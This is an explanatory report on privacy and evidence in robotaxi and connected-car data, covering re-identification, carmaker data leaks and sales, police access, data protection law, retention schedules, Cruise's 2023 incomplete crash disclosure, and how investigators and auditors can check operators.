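In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the approximate position of the nearest antenna, with no name. Four of these points, picked at random from a person's records, were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half.

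Somebody who has singled out a record still needs outside knowledge to put a name to it, such as four places where they saw a colleague or four dated posts they read online. Family members, employers and stalkers often know that much about a person. Once they find that person's record, they also learn everything else in it.

Making the data less precise helps little. The researchers found that uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would keep about 10^(−0.1), or 79%, of their uniqueness. Including more people doesn't offer much protection either. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a data set of 60 million.

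This has already happened with taxi records. New York City released data on its 2013 taxi trips with the cabs' licence numbers scrambled by a *hash*, a function that turns each number into a fixed code. There were so few possible licence numbers that a software developer could compute the code for every one and reverse the scrambling. Others matched trips to dated photographs of celebrities getting into cabs.

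Each robotaxi ride has two location points, a pickup and a drop-off. If an operator labels all of a rider's trips with the same random number, someone who knows about two of the rides has four points and can probably find the rest. Giving every trip a new number limits the exposure to the trips that person already knew about. Repeated morning trips from the same front door to the same office are still easy to link, so the operator should also remove the exact pickup and drop-off locations before releasing data to anyone who does not need them.

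### How controls failed at three carmakers

The best-documented failures come from ordinary connected cars, but robotaxis collect the same kinds of data, usually in larger amounts.

#### Tesla's recordings

Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that groups of employees shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, The Star, 2023). The recordings included views inside garages and a video of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings were anonymous, but former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made, as Fortune (2023) also reported.

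PetaPixel's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Images Captured by Customers' Cars* (2023) reports that Reuters could not obtain any of the images, and that some former employees said they had only seen sharing for legitimate work. Still, the accounts are hard to dismiss because nine people described the same habit.

Many of these employees needed to see recordings to label them for training, so a stronger password would not have prevented the sharing. The missing control was a limit on what they could do with recordings after opening them. A tool that let them view recordings but not copy them would have made sharing much harder, although they could still have photographed the screen.

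According to *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023), an owner filed a proposed class action the day after the report. Two US senators, Markey and Blumenthal, asked Tesla what technical measures restricted its staff and why those measures had failed. Tesla did not respond to Reuters, so outsiders could not tell whether the sharing had stopped or what the company had changed. Earlier that year, after an inquiry by the Dutch data protection authority, Tesla had separately changed Sentry Mode, its cars' parking surveillance feature, so that by default it would no longer film everyone who walked past.

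#### Volkswagen's location data

In December 2024 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars open to outsiders for months. An internal program had exposed the access keys to Cariad's cloud storage. For about 460,000 of the cars, the data included locations precise enough to follow a driver's habits, and reporters used them to trace the movements of two German politicians.

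The leaked locations of Volkswagen and Seat cars were accurate to about ten centimetres, but those of Audi and Skoda cars only to about ten kilometres. The leak did much less harm to Audi and Skoda drivers because somebody had decided beforehand to keep less precise locations for their cars. Volkswagen had collected the data to study batteries and charging, which hardly requires locations accurate to ten centimetres.

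The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported the security hole to Cariad, which closed it quickly. Cariad said it had found no sign of misuse by anyone else. Such a statement is only as reliable as the access log behind it, since a thief with valid keys can look much like an ordinary user.

#### General Motors' sale of driving data

General Motors' (GM) OnStar Smart Driver feature recorded where customers drove, how often they sped and how hard they braked. According to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026), GM deliberately sold this data to brokers, who could pass it to insurers to use in setting higher rates. Some drivers' rates did rise, according to Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal*. GM ended Smart Driver less than two months after The New York Times revealed the practice.

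The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process and sold data from millions of vehicles without consent. GM settled without admitting or denying this. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 13 January 2026 forbids GM to give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years GM must also do the following:

- obtain separate consent, outside the privacy policy, for each unrelated service that uses the data
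- collect no more than each purpose requires
- publish how long it keeps each type of data
- let customers obtain and delete their data, and switch off location tracking where the car allows it

Two definitions in the order would improve almost any operator's policy. Data that somebody can link to a vehicle identification number do not count as de-identified. A location counts as coarse only if it covers an area with a radius of at least 1,850 feet, about 560 metres.

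But the order binds only GM, and it excludes vehicles that fleet companies or other businesses use, so even a GM robotaxi would fall outside it. Other operators can still take it as a warning, because the FTC based its case on a general law against unfair and deceptive practices.

### What Waymo allows itself to do

Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy, updated on 25 August, that it records video inside the car during trips, but records cabin sound only during calls with support staff or when a passenger switches the microphones on. The second case is not in Waymo's older help page, *Cameras inside the car*, which promised that the microphones were never active unless someone called support. According to that page, Waymo uses the cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost items, help in emergencies, enforce rules and improve products. In *Cameras inside the car for safety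 and support*, Cruise described a similar limit on sound and said that support staff could watch live cabin video during a call.

The last of Waymo's purposes, "improving products", is the broadest, since it could include training almost any model. In April 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased page in Waymo's app with a switch to opt out of the use of cabin video for training generative AI. Waymo disputed parts of the draft page, Gizmodo reported. According to TechSpot, Waymo also said it had no plans to use the video for targeted advertising and that its systems were not designed to identify people with it.

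The August 2026 policy still allows Waymo to use camera data to develop products. Its list of riders' choices doesn't include opting out of model training, though the app may offer that option. A clearer policy would state whether Waymo trains models on cabin video, which models it trains, and whether passengers lose anything by refusing.

Waymo may share identifiers and data on app use with advertising partners. Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data* explains how to opt out, but the choice applies only to the app on the device where the rider makes it. A rider who buys a new phone should check the setting again.

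Waymo's policy sets no fixed retention period for cabin or street video. The company promises to keep personal information no longer than "reasonably necessary" for its purposes. An auditor cannot test that promise, because any period could count as reasonable. The FTC's order requires GM to set a specific retention period for each type of data, which an auditor can check.

### Police requests and reports to the police

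Police began asking for driverless cars' footage years before the services became common. After an Uber driver was murdered in December 2021, San Francisco police sought a warrant for hours of video from Waymo cars that had driven nearby that morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Car Footage Gives Police Controversial New Tool* (2023). In Chandler, Arizona, police used a warrant to get Waymo's video after a driver hit a cyclist and fled, Gizmodo Australia reported. IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage* notes that a San Francisco police training document also described driverless cars as a possible source of evidence.

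Video given to police can become public. In 2025 the Los Angeles police posted Waymo's video of a hit-and-run on YouTube to ask for help finding the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. The clip still carried Waymo's confidentiality notice. Publishing the clip was a reasonable use of evidence, but passers-by in such a video have no say in whether police publish it.

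Waymo told Gizmodo that it gives police no data without a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order. A judge has to approve a warrant, but a subpoena often needs no judge's approval beforehand. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said the company will challenge, narrow or reject requests without a proper legal basis. The headline overstates the policy, because a subpoena may be enough.

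The promise also covers only requests. In July 2026 police in San Mateo, California, took two teenagers out of a Waymo car after the company itself had reported suspected criminal activity, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). Waymo's privacy policy permits this because it allows disclosures to protect the rights, property or safety of Waymo, its customers or others. Such a clause is sensible if a passenger is being attacked, but it would be hard to defend if staff used it to report every passenger who looked suspicious. Waymo could publish the kinds of danger that justify a call, require a supervisor's approval where time allows, and log each case.

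Sentry Mode recordings from privately owned Teslas are usually on a drive in the car, so police can ask the owner for them. With robotaxis, one company holds footage from a whole city, which makes it easier to refuse an excessive request but also makes a single excessive order far more intrusive. The operator should ask police to name the place, the minutes and, if possible, the car. If it published a yearly count of the requests it received, narrowed and refused, outsiders could check how firmly it applies its policy.

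Suspicion of the cameras can also harm the service. During protests in Los Angeles in 2025, demonstrators damaged Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that police would use the video. WHYY's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* found no evidence that police had done so.

### What the law requires

#### California

Section 228.28 of California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the operator of a driverless fleet either to tell passengers in writing what personal information the ADS collects beyond what safe operation needs and how the operator will use it, or to anonymise that information. An operator that chooses disclosure can keep the data in identifiable form.

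The section requires written approval only for cars that a company sells or leases to a user, and the company cannot refuse use of the car to someone who withholds approval. Robotaxi passengers get neither protection. The section also sets no retention period and does not restrict which employees may watch the video.

Bystanders get even less protection than passengers. The written disclosure goes to passengers, and California DMV (2020) defined personal information as data linked to a vehicle's owner, lessee or passengers, so a pedestrian's face did not count. Nearly all exterior video also has some connection with safe driving, so an operator can argue that the section does not cover it. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, adds rights to see and delete personal data, but a pedestrian who does not know which car filmed the street will find them hard to use.

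#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone's recognisable face is personal data. An operator needs a legal basis for recording faces, must tell people about the recording, and may keep the footage only as long as the purpose requires. It must also assess the risks before monitoring public places on a large scale. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

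In 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a camera-equipped research car, although nobody had leaked any data. The car carried no signs telling other road users about the filming, and Volkswagen had not done the required risk assessment.

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR. People there can ask Waymo for footage from its exterior cameras, and they receive about 30 seconds of blurred video if they give the precise place and time. Providing these details is a burden, but without them Waymo would have to search its archive by face, which would be worse. According to Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights*, people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area can also object to the company's use of their data or ask it to restrict that use.

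These rights have exceptions. Waymo relies on its "legitimate interests" for much of its mapping and testing, which requires it to weigh its own needs against people's privacy. For detecting crime in the UK, it relies on a newer legal basis that doesn't require this weighing.

#### China

China's automotive data rules, in force since October 2021, treat street recordings as a matter of national security as well as privacy. They encourage companies to process data in the car and collect nothing by default. A company that has to film people outside the car for safety, and cannot get their consent, must anonymise the images before they leave the car, for example by blurring faces.

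The rules also define a class of "important data", which includes exterior video with faces or number plates, information about military areas, and personal information on more than 100,000 people, a number a robotaxi company would easily reach. Companies must store this data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Storing it in China protects people from possible misuse by foreign governments, but not by the Chinese authorities, who can easily obtain it.

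#### The United States and foreign technology

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bans passenger cars whose communications or automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027. The ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under such control cannot sell connected cars in the United States even if they build them there.

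The rule addresses the fear that a foreign government could order a supplier to hand over data or interfere with the cars. It doesn't address an employee of an American operator who watches recordings out of curiosity, or a cloud misconfiguration like Cariad's. It also excludes lidar hardware. A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts transactions that give people or companies linked to China, Russia and four other countries access to bulk data, including precise locations from more than 1,000 US devices. An operator that hires foreign contractors must check both who owns them and where they work.

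### Deleting for privacy and keeping for safety

Deleting recordings protects everyone in them, even from the company's future owners and future governments, but it can also destroy evidence of a fault that nobody has noticed yet. The invented fault described earlier occurs once in 5 million miles, in a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. If engineers recognise it after 20 weeks, it will have occurred about eight times, but with a 30-day limit, recordings of fewer than two of those events would remain.

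Faults can stay hidden for months. Zoox's cars had faulty prediction software for nearly eight months before the Las Vegas collision. Engineers would have needed data from that whole period to learn whether other cars had nearly collided.

Police also lose evidence when companies delete it. In the San Francisco case, a suspected thief used a Waymo car to get away, but the company had erased the cabin video by the time investigators filed their warrant in April 2026, Popular Science reported. The account information did not lead to the suspect either, according to Fox News. Faces in the exterior video were blurred, which Popular Science attributes to privacy law, but section 228.28 does not require blurring when a company has chosen disclosure.

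That is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify keeping every passenger's video in case one turns out to be a thief, since hardly any rides will interest the police. Investigators can ask a company to preserve particular footage while they seek a warrant, and asking promptly solves most of the problem.

The operator can avoid much of the conflict between privacy and safety by setting a separate retention period for each kind of data. Cabin video is highly private and reveals little about driving faults, while a record of surrounding vehicles' positions and the ADS's decisions reveals a lot about faults and is not very private. The following schedule is one possible starting point.

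| Data | Keep for | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin video | 7 days | A complaint, crash or police preservation request |
| Original exterior video | 30 days | Clips that belong to an open fault or a reported crash |
| Random sample of exterior video, blurred | 1 year | None |
| Positions of nearby objects and the ADS's decisions, without images or rider numbers | 3 years | Longer for an open fault |
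| Exact pickup and drop-off points linked to a rider | 90 days | Disputes and tax records |
| Access logs | 3 years after the recording is gone | An open misuse inquiry |

California's three-year rule for sensor data from collisions overrides the shorter retention periods. Privacy rules can allow for safety work. The FTC's order, for example, exempts safety investigations and recalls from its consent and deletion requirements. Such an exemption needs a case number and an end date, because an operator could otherwise label its whole archive a safety investigation.

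The schedule still has a gap. If the ADS never recognised a school bus, the object list contains no bus, and after 30 days only the random sample might show it. Suppose the operator keeps 1% of its exterior video. The chance that the sample includes at least one of eight missed buses is

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 0.08

A larger sample would improve detection only slowly and would expose many more people. The operator could find more of these failures with far less footage by keeping blurred video longer only around scheduled school bus stops, during the hours when children use them. It would need stricter access rules for this video, because most of the people in it would be children.

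## Giving investigators and auditors the evidence

An outsider who suspects a fault usually has to ask the operator for the evidence, because the operator owns the recordings, the software and the remote staff's logs. The operator can mislead an investigator without falsifying anything, by choosing a favourable camera angle, stopping a video early or answering only the questions it is asked.

### What an outsider needs

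To check a company's account of one incident, an investigator needs:

- the raw recordings from every sensor, from well before the incident until the car's final stop
- the exact software version, with the map and settings in use
- what the automated driving system (ADS) detected and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering
- the remote staff's messages, with times and the pictures on their screens
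- proof that nobody has altered the evidence or left anything out

A video of a car passing a school bus does not show who made the decision. In Austin on 12 January 2026, the record of the question sent from the car and the agent's reply, "No", showed that a person had given the automated driving system a wrong answer.

A car can compute a hash of each recording, a code that changes if even one pixel does, and immediately send it to someone outside the company. An investigator can later recompute the hash and compare it with the one sent to check that the recording is unaltered. If each file is numbered and contains the previous file's hash, a missing file leaves a visible gap. This method can't recover an event that the car never saved.

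The list of incidents also has to be complete. Suppose an operator has left 10% of them off its list, and an investigator has 30 incidents from police, complaints and school bus cameras. If each had the same chance of omission, the chance that all 30 appear on the list is

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

The comparison would therefore expose the omissions about 96% of the time. It works less well for inconspicuous failures, because outsiders tend to report events that the operator would find hard to omit.

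### Cruise and the 20-foot drag

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to a blog post by Cruise, the ADS had detected and tracked the woman correctly before the collision but misclassified the impact as a side collision. It therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also prevented the ADS from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane.

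Cruise controlled the evidence from the first night. The police let the company take the car back to its own facility instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. This comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the car dragging the woman. It was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28 am, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then, an engineer had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with her underneath, and had posted this at 3:45 am in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 employees had received the information before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

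#### What officials saw and heard

| Officials | Contact on 3 October | Did Cruise mention the dragging? | Access to the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video call, 9:05 am | No | Played over a faulty connection |
| NHTSA | Video call, 10:30 am | No | File sent at 1:40 pm |
| California DMV | Meeting, 11:30 am | No | Disputed; file sent on 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call, about 12:30 pm | No | File sent on 19 October |
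| City transport agency, police and fire department | Video call, 3:30 pm | Yes, when officials asked | Played clearly during the call |

Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In the NHTSA meeting, the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants said the presenter also paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. The team had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue" in its preparatory notes, but nobody raised it.

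The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees recalled showing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full version, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the end.

The afternoon meeting supports part of that conclusion. City officials, who could see the video clearly, noticed the second movement themselves and had the video replayed as many as six times. DMV officials would probably have asked about the movement too if they had seen it as clearly, although some Cruise employees said the regulators had looked away in shock.

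On 10 October the DMV asked for all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the collision until police told remote staff to disable the car. Three days later Cruise showed a six-camera version without the lower front views, which had captured the impact and the dragging most clearly. A DMV official objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

Cruise gave journalists less evidence, showing them a slowed-down clip that ended at about the moment of impact. Its staff also kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even after senior communications staff knew it had moved again.

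#### The written reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order already required a description of events before, during and after a crash. A Cruise paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. He sent the draft to lawyers who did know, but the report that went to NHTSA still left out the dragging.

Cruise reported nothing new in its ten-day update. The paralegal had asked colleagues for any new information and about the woman's condition, and he took a reply about her condition as an answer to both questions. Nobody reviewed the update before he filed it. Cruise finally described the movement in its 30-day report on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

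#### Why Cruise failed to disclose it

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors, collected more than 205,000 documents, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and coordination, an "us versus them" attitude and a misunderstanding of what a regulated company owes its regulators. Executives had also concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. Fortune (2024) summarised this as a fixation on shifting blame to the human driver. Cruise accepted the findings.

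This explains the first few hours well, because early news stories did leave out the Nissan, and Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that employees knew about the dragging that night. It is less convincing for what came later, because senior managers discussed the dragging on the morning of 3 October and decided not to correct the public statement. Two interviewees also described a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed, though their accounts were second-hand.

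In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission goes further than the law firm's finding in January, so the firm's review should not be treated as conclusive about intent.

#### Lost permits, fines and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the pullover. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. It later paid a $112,500 penalty to California in the CPUC case, a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA also required the company to do additional reporting for at least two years.

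The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company owned largely by General Motors. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. Cruise never resumed its passenger service and, according to the California State Assembly, never regained its permit to operate without a human driver. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, though the Assembly's briefing dates this to October.

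### What a crash recorder should save

The read-only recorder that California now requires must cover at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the rules set no minimum for the time after impact. A recorder that saved nothing after the Cruise car first hit the woman would apparently have met this requirement and shown none of the dragging. A better rule would require recording until the car has stopped for good and somebody has confirmed that the scene is safe.

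UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping takes a different approach. Its recorder keeps a log of events instead of sensor data.

| | California | UN Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Sensor data | Time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions |
| When it records | At least the 30 seconds before a collision | Whenever a listed event occurs |
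| Software version | Not in the recorder requirement | The log must allow identification of the version |
| Retention | Three years after a collision | New entries may overwrite old ones when the storage is full |

The European-style log would have shown that the Cruise car detected a collision and then began a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. Investigators would have asked why the car moved after a collision, but without video the log could not have shown them that a person was under it. A driverless fleet needs both event logs and video, as well as a log of remote staff's messages, which neither of these requirements clearly covers.

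### What California can demand

At the time of the crash, Cruise concluded that it did not have to send the DMV a written account, because the state's narrative crash form applied to test vehicles and its car was operating under a deployment permit. Companies with deployed fleets must now give the DMV their full federal crash reports. This closes the gap in written reporting, but the DMV would not have learned about the dragging from Cruise's federal reports until 3 November, because Cruise left it out of the first two.

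After a reported collision, the California DMV's deployment rules let the department request video marked with the objects the ADS was tracking, the car's speed and acceleration, the distance and relative speed of objects in its path, and the steering and braking commands.

The department also has two ways to demand information about an incident that caused no collision. It can send a *Preliminary Information Notice* when, for example, it receives a police notice or a credible public report. It can shorten the deadline if it believes there may be an imminent hazard, such as a car that runs red lights. It can send a *Request for Information* for similar reasons, including safety issues that other agencies or the public report, but this request has no special provision for urgent deadlines.

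With either one, the DMV can ask the company to identify every incident of the same type and to provide:

- the contributing factors
- photographs and videos
- times, coordinates and vehicle identification numbers
- the software version
- what the company did to resolve the incident and prevent another

These powers are useful for investigating systematic failures because the DMV can start from one red-light violation and ask for all the others. Their weakness is that a company only has to make a "good faith effort" to answer within a "reasonable time". The DMV should therefore make its requests as precise as the one on 10 October 2023, which specified the number of cameras and the start and end of the video. It should also ask for the original files, their hashes and the search the company used to find similar incidents.

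A company that gives a misleading or late answer can lose its permit after 30 days' notice, or immediately if it misrepresented safety information. Someone who stops a video halfway through a briefing might still argue that the department received no false information. Officials can avoid that argument by following each briefing with a written question, such as "Did the car move again after it first stopped?"

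### Federal investigations

NHTSA usually begins an investigation with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which it looks for signs of a safety defect. It then closes the case or moves to an *engineering analysis*, which may lead to a recall. On 16 October 2023, it opened a preliminary evaluation of Cruise that covered four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and NHTSA cited social media posts for the other two.

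During an investigation, NHTSA can send the company an *information request*, a list of questions with a deadline and penalties for not answering. It can ask for information that crash reports leave out, such as simulations, internal studies and the number of similar encounters. A company that claims confidentiality must still give NHTSA the full answer, along with a redacted copy for the public. NHTSA could therefore know how often Waymo's cars drove through school zones, even though the numbers were blank in the public copy.

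The NTSB relies more on cooperation. Under its *party system*, it invites organisations whose staff, products or operations were involved to supply technical experts. Parties help gather the facts and may propose findings, but do not write the NTSB's analysis or decide the probable cause. They may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they need permission to release information about the investigation.

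The NTSB named both Waymo and the school district as parties to its Austin school bus investigation. Waymo's engineers can explain the software, and the district has footage from its own buses, so investigators do not depend on the company alone. When no outside camera records a collision, there may be no one who can contradict the company's experts. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and remove a party that breaks the rules, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after Tesla released information about a fatal crash.

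### What companies let the public see

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold crash narratives and ADS versions from the public. In the 2025 reports as NHTSA first published them, Tesla had the narratives of its robotaxi crashes withheld, while Waymo generally left its own public. Waymo also publishes crash data with the federal report numbers, so outsiders can match its statistics to individual reports.

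Readers of Waymo's reports can often tell whether another driver hit a stationary robotaxi or the robotaxi drove into something. Because Tesla's narratives were withheld, readers had only categories such as the type of object and the severity of any injury, which are rarely enough to group crashes by cause.

A public narrative can leave out the most important fact. Cruise's first report described the Nissan, the woman and the collision but omitted that the Cruise car then dragged her. Outsiders should compare narratives with police reports and videos.

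### What outside reviewers can find

The reviewers' assignments limited what the reviews of Cruise could find. Quinn Emanuel examined whether the company had told officials the truth, not whether its cars were safe. It interviewed no regulators, although what they had seen was in dispute. Exponent examined the technical causes of one crash. Neither firm was checking the fleet for other faults.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise hired Exponent. A company that pays for a review can usually decide its scope and who reads it. Payment doesn't make a finding false, though, and Quinn Emanuel criticised its clients harshly. A CPUC judge had ordered Cruise to submit Quinn Emanuel's report with its settlement motion, and Cruise published it shortly before the deadline. The public version of Exponent's analysis omits confidential business information.

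Missing records and witnesses also limited the investigation. A contractor had taken more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, some showing a trail of blood. Cruise's access records showed who had opened the incident database but not who had viewed those files. Two remote staff in Arizona had told a Cruise interviewer what they saw as the crash happened, and one had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after Cruise laid off staff in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

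A broader audit needs a standard, such as UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous vehicles. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment and lists topics that the safety case has to address. It does not set a minimum score for driving, so an auditor may find the safety case complete while the current software still has a dangerous fault. Audits also go out of date quickly. If an auditor had approved Waymo's school bus behaviour in July 2025, that approval would have been little evidence of how safely the software released on 20 August behaved.

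Random checks can miss a rare fault even when every file is genuine. Suppose an operator has 1,000 incident files, five of which show the same fault, and an auditor reads 50 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is about

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

An auditor would do better to search all the files for particular situations, such as a car that moves again after a collision. It also helps to run the software on scenes the company has not seen in advance.

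### Trade secrets and passengers' privacy

Companies argue that competitors could learn from crash narratives and version numbers what their software can't do and how often they change it. That argument is reasonable for source code and detailed designs. Version numbers are easier to protect, because NHTSA could publish a random label for each release. Outsiders could then see that six crashes involved the same software without learning what was in it. Companies have a weak case for withholding whole narratives when a large competitor publishes its own.

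Privacy is a better reason to withhold video. Recordings show passengers and bystanders, and nobody should have to see their own injuries online. Cruise's chief executive reportedly wanted to show journalists only four seconds of the crash to avoid showing the woman's injuries. But investigators can watch the original on a secure system while the public gets a blurred version or a written account. Cruise could have protected the woman's privacy and still told the public that the car dragged her about 20 feet.

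Disclosure can also make employees more guarded. Quinn Emanuel's report reproduces many of their chat messages, and engineers who expect to see their words in print may stop writing down their doubts. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping voluntary reports of near misses and early engineering theories confidential. They should not do the same for recordings, software versions or commands, which are facts about what the car did. Some engineers will still write less, but losing the basic evidence would harm an investigation more.

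### Could the audit have found a hidden failure?

A reader can use these questions to judge a published audit. If the answer to any of the first five is no, even a careful auditor could have missed a serious failure.

1. Did the auditor choose which incidents to examine, from a list checked against police reports, complaints and outside footage?
2. Did the auditor have the original recordings from every relevant camera, continuing until the car's final stop?
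3. Does the audit name the software version in each incident, and does it cover the release now on the road?
4. Did the auditor see the remote staff's messages and speak to the people involved, including any who had left the company?
5. Could the auditor verify that the files were unaltered and that none were missing?
6. Did the auditor search for specific failures and test the software on unfamiliar scenes? If the audit relied on a random sample, does it give the chance of missing a rare fault?
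7. Could the auditor report a danger directly to the regulator and publish the findings without the operator's approval?
8. Does the published version say who paid, what the auditor did not examine, and which requests the company refused?
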